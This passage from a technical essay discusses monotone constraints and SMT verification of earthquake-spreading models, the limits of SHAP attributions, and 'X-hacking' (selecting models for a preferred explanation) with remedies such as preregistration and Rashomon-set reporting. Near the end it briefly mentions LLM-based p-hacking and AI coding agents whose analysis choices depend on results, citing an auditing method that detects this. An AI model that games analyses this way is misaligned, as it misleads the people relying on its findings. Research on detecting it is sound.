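| XGBoost, unconstrained | 12 | 74.0–84.2% | 0% |
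| XGBoost, constrained | 12 | 68.3–70.0% | 100% |
| EBM, unconstrained | 4 | 74.6–80.1% | 3.3% |
| EBM, constrained | 4 | 67.9–70.5% | 100% |
| EBM, all four features constrained | 1 | 67.2% | 100% |

No model was both above 80% accuracy and fully compliant. Constraining three features lowered the main XGBoost model's accuracy from 82.5% to 69.3%. Always predicting "no spreading" would be right 58% of the time, so the model lost more than half of its advantage over that trivial rule. Most of the drop seems to come from the shaking rule, since constraining that feature alone took the best EBM from 80.1% to 70.5%.

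### Proving that a model obeys a rule

Formal verification can prove that a tree model obeys the rule for every possible input, which full compliance on 120 profiles can't. Each tree divides the possible inputs into boxes and gives a constant output in each, so the whole model is a finite, if very large, set of boxes. An SMT solver is a program that takes a list of logical and arithmetic conditions and either finds values that satisfy all of them or proves that there are none. To verify a rule, Kumar uses the solver to search for an input that breaks it.

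One of his rules is that a model should not predict spreading where the groundwater is more than 5 metres deep. His worked example uses two small trees, whose outputs add up to the log odds of spreading:

- The first tree gives 0.3 or 0.5 if the groundwater is less than 2.5 metres deep. Otherwise it gives −0.1 for shaking below 0.42 $g$ and 0.05 for stronger shaking.
- The second tree gives 0.2 within 1 kilometre of an open edge and −0.3 further away.

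If the depth is over 5 metres, the first tree can give only −0.1 or 0.05. Adding 0.2 from the second tree gives a total of up to 0.25, and the model predicts spreading when the total is positive. The solver therefore returns a counterexample, such as a depth of 5.5 metres, a distance of 0.5 kilometres and shaking of 0.45 $g$. If the second tree had given −0.1 near the edge, the total could not have exceeded −0.05, and the solver would have proved the rule.

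The real XGBoost model has 100 trees with 2,380 leaves, and most checks took no more than a few seconds. The shaking rule is harder to check because it compares two inputs. A direct proof for the constrained model took 480 seconds. Because a sum of monotone trees is monotone, it is enough to prove that each tree is monotone, which took 0.6 seconds in total.

A solver can find violations that sampling misses. Another of Kumar's rules forbids the model from predicting spreading at sites that are more than 2.5 kilometres from an open edge and have shaking below 0.35 $g$. He tested the unconstrained model on a grid of 1.6 billion inputs and found no violation, while the solver found one in 0.19 seconds. The violations lay on almost flat ground, between 2.500 and 2.505 kilometres from the edge. This is an impressive demonstration of the method, but I doubt that an engineer would reject a model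 over a strip five metres wide next to a threshold that someone chose. Researchers who report a solver's yes-or-no result should also report some measure of how large any violation is.

### Why SHAP can't replace the proof

For one site with groundwater 5.65 metres deep, the unconstrained model predicted spreading with 91% confidence, which breaks the groundwater rule. The SHAP values were +1.67 for distance, +0.61 for shaking, +0.52 for slope and −0.12 for groundwater. An engineer reading them would see nothing wrong. Groundwater counts against spreading, as it should. The model breaks the rule because groundwater counts too little to outweigh the other features, and this small contribution also puts groundwater last in the ranking.

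A larger sample of SHAP plots would not establish how the model responds to changes in its inputs either, because each attribution describes the prediction for one input relative to an average. In a model with a single feature, that feature's Shapley value is the prediction minus the average prediction, whether the model's curve is rising or falling at that point. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a much more general result for methods whose attributions sum to the prediction minus a baseline, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Without strong further assumptions, one can't conclude that these attributions help a user do better than random guessing about how a reasonably flexible model would behave if the input changed.

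Plots over many cases can still reveal a problem. Kumar's plot of SHAP values against shaking shows a sharp drop between 0.42 and 0.52 $g$. Such a drop is a good reason to look for a violation, but a plot without a drop doesn't rule out a violation.

### Why the constraint was free for cancer and costly for earthquakes

The amount of data doesn't explain the difference. Kumar trained on 5,832 sites, and in the cancer study constraints did not reduce performance with 6,000 patients or even with 400. The performance measure doesn't explain it either, since a related earthquake study also found a large fall in AUC, from 0.88 to 0.80.

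That study, *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* by Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026), offers a better explanation. In their EBM, the curve for shaking was positive between about 0.42 and 0.51 $g$ and strongly negative above that. Some of the training data fit this pattern. Of the 35 training sites with shaking above 0.51 $g$ and groundwater less than 1.2 metres deep, which should be at high risk, only two had spread. Hsiao and colleagues suspect that a factor missing from the data, such as soil type, protected the others.

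All the sites come from one earthquake, so the strength of shaking probably also indicates where in the city a site is, and thus what soil it stands on. A model can use this information if its prediction is free to rise and fall as shaking increases, but a constrained model can't, and no other feature carries the same information. In the cancer data, by contrast, the ups and downs were apparently mostly noise, or the other features could make up for their loss.

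If this is right, some of the accuracy lost to the constraint came from recognising parts of Christchurch. The test sites were from the same city and earthquake, so the pattern helped there too, as the copyright tag helped with the horse photographs. In another earthquake, the strongest shaking would occur on different soil, and the unconstrained model could do much worse than its 82.5%. But the constrained model also lacks data on soil type, and neither study tested its models on a second earthquake.

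Hsiao and colleagues edited the EBM's curves by hand instead of retraining the model. They fitted smooth monotone curves for groundwater and shaking to the parts they trusted, used a step function for distance to the river, and replaced the parts of the pair terms that disagreed most. Accuracy fell from 80% to 75%. On the test sites, the edits corrected 56 predictions but made 109 correct ones wrong, 78 of which became false alarms.

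One of the predictions that the edit made wrong was for site 2639, which lies 90 metres from the river, experienced shaking of 0.52 $g$ and did not spread. The original model was right, but mainly because its term for distance and shaking contributed −3.7, as if strong shaking near a river made spreading very unlikely. In the edited model the same term contributed +3.2, and the prediction was wrong. Hsiao and colleagues consider the new reasoning more trustworthy. I agree that the old reasoning is a poor basis for predicting spreading in the next earthquake, but someone who wants to know which sites in this dataset spread is better off with the original, implausible model.

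### Knowledge that a monotone constraint can't express

A constraint fixes the direction of an effect, but many rules concern its level or a combination of features. The table shows which of Kumar's rules the solver proved for each model. A fourth rule, a weaker version of the last one for flat ground, held for the same model.

| Model | Groundwater below 5 m: no spreading | More shaking never lowers risk | Far from edge, weak shaking: no spreading |
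|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, unconstrained | violated | violated | violated |
| XGBoost, three constraints | violated | proved | violated |
| EBM, unconstrained | violated | violated | violated |
| EBM, shaking constrained | violated | proved | violated |
| EBM, all four constrained | violated | proved | proved |

Even the last model broke the groundwater rule slightly, predicting a probability of 50.3% at a depth of 5.003 metres. Kumar recommends a loop of training, verifying, adding constraints where the solver finds violations, and verifying again. Constraints also make verification easier. If a model is monotone in all four features, its highest prediction for deep groundwater must occur at the shallowest depth the rule covers, right beside an open edge, on the steepest slope and with the strongest shaking, so it is enough to check that one combination.

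Other knowledge compares two features. A payment more than two months overdue should count for more than one that is between one and two months overdue. Chen calls this pairwise monotonicity. If $x_1$ counts the longer delays and $x_2$ the shorter ones, it requires that

$$f(x_1,\ x_2 + c) \le f(x_1 + c,\ x_2) \quad \text{for every } c > 0$$

Requiring the model's output to increase with each feature doesn't ensure that it treats long delays as at least as bad as short ones. The model $0.1x_1 + 0.2x_2$, where $x_1$ counts long delays and $x_2$ counts short ones, meets that requirement but treats short delays as worse. Changing the features sometimes solves the problem. If the model instead receives the total number of late payments and the number of long delays, replacing a short delay with a long one raises only the second feature, so an increasing constraint on that feature expresses the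 rule.

Shapley values can make a model that satisfies such a rule appear to violate it. In Chen's example, $f = \min(0.2x_1 + 0.1x_2,\ 0.3)$, where $x_1$ is the number of long delays and $x_2$ the number of short ones, a long delay always counts at least as much as a short one. For a customer with ten long delays and one short one, and a baseline of zero, the Shapley values are 0.25 for the long delays together and 0.05 for the short one, so each long delay gets only 0.025. Integrated gradients give 0.029 per long delay and 0.014 for the short one, which is the right order.

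Some features have no single direction to constrain. Categories such as loan type have no natural order, and Koklev left features like age unconstrained because their effect on default may go down and then up. In Hsiao and colleagues' original model of the earthquake data, the most influential term combined shaking with elevation. They did not edit it, because elevation has no clear physical effect of its own and may be a proxy for soil or closeness to a river. An engineer who distrusts that term can remove elevation from the model or, better, measure the soil.

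## Searching for a model that gives a preferred explanation

A bank that wants to show that postcode hardly matters in its lending could train many models, keep the accurate ones and report whichever attributes the least importance to postcode. In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) use the title term for deliberately searching for a model that produces a desired explanation with acceptable accuracy. The analyst misleads by leaving out the other models and doesn't have to falsify anything. The reported model does attribute little importance to postcode, and a reviewer would accept each choice behind it, such as how to fill in missing values or which kind of model to train.

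This is formally the same selection as the plausibility criterion. If $p(f)$ measures how well the attributions of model $f$ agree with a written statement, both look for

$$\max_{f \in R(\epsilon)} p(f)$$

in the set of good models $R(\epsilon)$, as the one-standard-error rule does. An engineer may take the statement from physics and a lobbyist from a client, but the calculation is the same. Sharma and colleagues present no evidence that anyone has published an X-hacked result. They expect it from inexperienced analysts as well as dishonest ones.

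### Comparison with p-hacking

The name comes from p-hacking. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a researcher who tries reasonable choices of data, variables and tests until one gives a statistically significant result, then reports only that one. At the usual 5% threshold, 20 independent tests of effects that don't exist produce at least one significant result with probability $1 - 0.95^{20} = 64\%$. Similarly, if postcode has a near-zero attribution in 10% of good models, an analyst who independently trains 20 good models finds at least one such model with probability $1 - 0.9^{20} = 88\%$.

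People can search for a model that gives a preferred explanation without realizing it. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes researchers who alternate between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" tests for months, until they forget which came first. Someone who retrains a model because its attributions look odd, and stops when they look right, is making the same mistake.

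X-hacking is harder to correct than p-hacking. Statisticians can adjust a p-value for the number of tests because its distribution is known when there is no effect, but attributions have no such standard distribution. Repeating a study on new data also tends not to reproduce a p-hacked effect, but it usually does reproduce an X-hacked explanation. In the clinic with two nearly identical instruments, the model $2x_1$ gives the second reading a marginal Shapley value of zero for every new patient.

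### Results on 23 datasets

Sharma and colleagues trained a baseline random forest with default settings on each of 23 public datasets. They then checked whether the baseline's most important feature, by mean absolute SHAP value, stayed in the top three in more accurate models. For about a third of the datasets, they found no model within the time allowed that was more accurate than the baseline and ranked the feature below third. For a similar share, almost every more accurate model ranked it below third.

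The second group doesn't show that an analyst can obtain any explanation they want. If almost every better model ranks the feature lower than the baseline does, the baseline's ranking is unusual, and an analyst would have to pick one of the few exceptions to keep the feature near the top. An analyst has the most freedom over that feature's rank in the remaining datasets, where the better models disagree.

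The direction of an effect can also differ between models. On heart disease data, SHAP values for height fell as height rose in several models that beat the baseline. In other models, including the baseline, the values rose or had no linear trend. An analyst could publish only a plot that shows the falling trend, as evidence that height protects against heart disease.

Sharma and colleagues ran a directed search that targeted the baseline's top four features in each dataset, 92 in all. They count 20 of these as robust because the search found no "defensible" model for them. However, they call a model "defensible" if it is accurate enough, so for some of the 20 the search may only have failed to beat the baseline. The other 72 did not necessarily become unimportant, because the search recorded how far their attributions fell but did not require them to fall below any particular level.

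The accuracy requirement was also loose. A model only had to match or beat a default random forest, so if the baseline was right 75% of the time and the best model 80%, every model in between counted as good. Some test sets were small. The German loan data contain 1,000 cases, and the researchers used a fifth of them for testing, so an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about three points. They computed the SHAP values on only 100 test cases. A stricter accuracy requirement and more data would probably leave an analyst fewer models to choose from.

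### Why credit can move between features

Sharma and colleagues also simulated two features that depend on one hidden quantity, each with its own noise, and a target that is a weighted sum of the two features. Without noise, they could shift credit from one feature to the other and keep the same accuracy. The shift reduced accuracy slightly when there was a little noise and considerably when there was a lot. In another simulation, they could reverse the direction of a feature's SHAP values without losing accuracy only if other features contained the same information.

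For linear models, we can calculate how much freedom there is. Let $\beta_j$ be the weight of feature $j$ in the best linear model, and $v_j$ the variance of the part of that feature that a linear combination of the others can't predict. If we force the weight to be $w$ and refit the other weights, the mean squared error rises by $(w-\beta_j)^2 v_j$. With a margin of $\epsilon$, the weight can therefore be anywhere in the range

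$$\beta_j \pm \sqrt{\epsilon / v_j}$$

In the clinic example, the best weight for the second reading is 1 and the lowest possible error is 1.00. If the readings have a correlation of $\rho$, then $v_2 = 1-\rho^2$.

| Correlation | Weight of second reading, $\epsilon = 0.02$ | Weight of second reading, $\epsilon = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 to 1.14 | 0.78 to 1.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 to 1.16 | 0.74 to 1.26 |
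| 0.9 | 0.68 to 1.32 | 0.49 to 1.51 |
| 0.99 | 0.00 to 2.00 | −0.59 to 2.59 |

When the two readings have a correlation of 0.99, an analyst who accepts 5% more error can report a model in which a higher second reading lowers the prediction. When the readings are independent, accepting the same extra error barely changes the weight on the second reading.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that nobody can manipulate SHAP values without changing accuracy if all features are independent. This is true only of models close to the best possible one. With independent readings, the models $x_1$ and $x_2$ both have an error of 2, but SHAP attributes the first model's predictions entirely to the first reading and the second model's entirely to the second. X-hacking is therefore possible even with independent features if the required accuracy is low.

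Experts thus have the most models to choose from when features are nearly interchangeable, which is also when finding one with a plausible explanation is least informative. An expert who expects the first instrument to matter will find $2x_1$, and one who expects the second to matter will find $2x_2$. Knowing that the second instrument often breaks is still a good reason to choose $2x_1$, but finding that model doesn't strengthen the reason.

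### What a selected explanation is evidence for

Suppose an expert believes that late payments are the best predictor of default. If the belief is true, 80% of good models rank late payments first, and if it is false, 30% do. When a selector picks one good model without looking at its attributions and it ranks late payments first, the result favours the belief by a factor of $0.8/0.3 = 2.7$. If an analyst instead trains $k$ good models independently and reports one that ranks late payments first whenever there is one, the factor is

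$$\frac{1-0.2^k}{1-0.7^k}$$

The factor is 1.5 for three models and 1.001 for twenty. In practice it would fall more slowly, because models trained on the same data are not independent. Even so, if the analyst searches enough models, one will match whether or not the belief is true. The attributions still describe the selected model, which relies on late payments, but they no longer support the belief that led the analyst to select it.

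The same search can provide evidence if the analyst reports all of it. Finding that sixteen of twenty models match would support the belief, and finding none in a thorough search would be strong evidence against it.

Statisticians call this kind of circularity double dipping. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of researchers who find no overall change in the activity of a group of neurons, then split the neurons by their initial activity. Activity seems to rise in the neurons that started low. Some of these neurons probably measured low at first by chance, so their activity would seem to rise even without a real effect.

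Using data twice is not always wrong, as *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues. It quotes a definition by Kriegeskorte and colleagues, under which double dipping invalidates a test when the result would depend on the selection criterion if there were no real effect. Someone who selects the most accurate model and then finds its attributions plausible can therefore still count this as some evidence, but not someone who selected the model for plausibility.

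Philosophers have a related debate about predictivism, the view that evidence confirms a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when someone built the theory to fit it (*Prediction versus Accommodation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018). The calculation above doesn't depend on predictivism, because the factor falls even if the expert stated the belief long before anyone trained a model.

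### Writing down the domain knowledge before training

A dated statement of the expectation prevents a selector from changing it to suit a model they have already found. It does little against X-hacking, where the analyst starts with a conclusion and could register it openly. To restrict the search, the plan must also specify the candidate models, the accuracy margin, the attribution method, the plausibility score and the selection rule.

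Evidence from economics suggests that this detail matters. Brodeur and Cook, in *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, examined 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading journals. Registering a study in advance made no meaningful difference to the distribution of results, but studies with a complete analysis plan had significantly less p-hacking. In the published version, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) add that many registrations are not detailed enough to constrain what researchers do with the data.

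Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, adapt pre-registration to machine learning in two stages. Before training, researchers record the question, the features, the data and the measure of success. Before opening the test data, they record the finished model and any changes of plan. The paper's form has no question about expected attributions, so anyone selecting models by the plausibility of their attributions would need to add one to the first stage.

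Six doctoral students tried the form on a survey about depression in teenagers. Several needed reminders to commit to one approach. When Hofman and colleagues asked what they would do about a disappointing test result, three described steps that reused the test data. A form alone evidently won't stop people from adjusting a model after seeing results they dislike.

An outsider can't easily check whether an analyst tried other models before registering the plan. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) studied counterfactual explanations rather than feature attributions, and found that selective reporting is hard to detect even with full access to the stated procedure. They recommend constraining the procedure instead of relying on later detection.

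### Reporting the attributions of all good models

Sharma and colleagues propose that a reviewer train many plausible models and draw a histogram of the attribution across them. If the published value lies far in the tail, the analyst may have searched for a model that produces it. DFKI's *ICML 2025* (2025), a press release from the German research centre where most of the team works, also recommends disclosing the whole search space, including the data preparation and accuracy measures.

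Woźnica and colleagues offer a single score for how much choice a set of good models gives an analyst. If $s_j$ is the share of good models that place feature $j$ among their top $k$, the score is

$$1 - \max_j s_j$$

They interpret zero as meaning that no manipulation is possible without losing accuracy, but it only means that all good models agree on one feature. The 21 electrospinning models score zero because they all rank concentration first, yet they agree no better than chance on the other three settings. The score also can't exceed $1 - k/n$ for a dataset with $n$ features, because every model has $k$ features in its top $k$. With four features and $k = 3$, the maximum is 0.25, so scores from datasets with different numbers of features aren't comparable.

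The set of good models can depend heavily on the sample. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) drew 500 samples, with replacement, from one simulated dataset of 124 cases. The number of good decision trees per sample varied from ten to over ten thousand. In one sample, the importance of one feature ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 across the good trees, so some of them didn't need it. In another sample, its importance ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, so all of them needed it. An importance interval computed from a single dataset, such as model class reliance, can therefore mislead.

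Their remedy is to find all good models $R_b$ in each new sample $b$, calculate the share in which feature $j$ has importance $\phi_j$ of at most $t$, and average over the samples:

$$P_j(t) = E_b\!\left[\frac{|\{f \in R_b : \phi_j(f) \le t\}|}{|R_b|}\right]$$

In simulations, intervals based on this distribution contained the feature's importance in the true process 95% of the time. Each of the other methods compared failed almost completely for at least one feature.

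The main limitation is that researchers can list every good model for only a few model classes, such as sparse decision trees and linear models. A partial list may be enough in practice. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compared feature rankings based on the best 100 trees with those based on at least 10,000. On a bank dataset, the ranking from the best 100 trees had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the ranking from the larger set, while the ranking from the single best tree had a correlation of −0.22 with it.

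A histogram of good models also can't show whether an unusual model was X-hacked or is a sound exception, such as the only horse classifier that ignores the copyright tag. Someone selecting a model can still choose the exception, but should report how unusual it is and give a reason for the choice other than its attributions.

### Keeping separate data for selection and explanation

Choosing a model on one set of cases and computing its attributions on another removes the part of a high plausibility score that was due to luck, but not the effect of having searched for a model with a preferred explanation. The same model will give similar attributions on both sets, so an X-hacked model passes this check as easily as one chosen without such a search.

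A stronger check is to repeat the whole procedure, including training, on separate data and select the model by accuracy alone. If late payments rank first again, this is new evidence about them, because nobody selected the second model for its attributions. However, both samples may still contain the same shortcut.

When a program runs the search, an auditor can rerun it. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) does this with AI agents that write and run data analyses. It resets an agent and reruns the agent on resampled data to detect whether the choice of analysis depends on the results the agent sees, then corrects the reported p-value. The method doesn't cover attributions, but a selector could similarly rerun the program and have it search for the opposite explanation. If the program finds an equally accurate model that ranks late payments last, the first model's match with the preferred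 explanation is no evidence that late payments matter.

### Judging the chosen model on shifted data

Accuracy under distribution shift is a separate outcome from plausibility, so it can count as evidence even after someone has selected a model for its attributions. The selector should also test the rejected models on the same data, because otherwise a good result might only show that the shift was mild.

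The shift also has to be relevant to the expert's reason for choosing the model. In the clinic example, a failure of the second instrument favours $2x_1$ over $2x_2$, which supports an expert who distrusted that instrument. A loss of correlation between the readings harms both models equally, so it favours neither. If a selector tries several models on the shifted data and keeps the best, that model's score on the shifted data is also biased upwards.

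This safeguard tests whether the chosen model predicts well, which is often what a selector wants to know. It can't test the bank's statement that postcode hardly matters, since a model can remain accurate in a new city while relying heavily on postcode. To check that statement, an auditor could change the postcode on real applications and see whether the decisions change. The auditor could also compare decisions across neighbourhoods, in case the model uses other features as a substitute for postcode.
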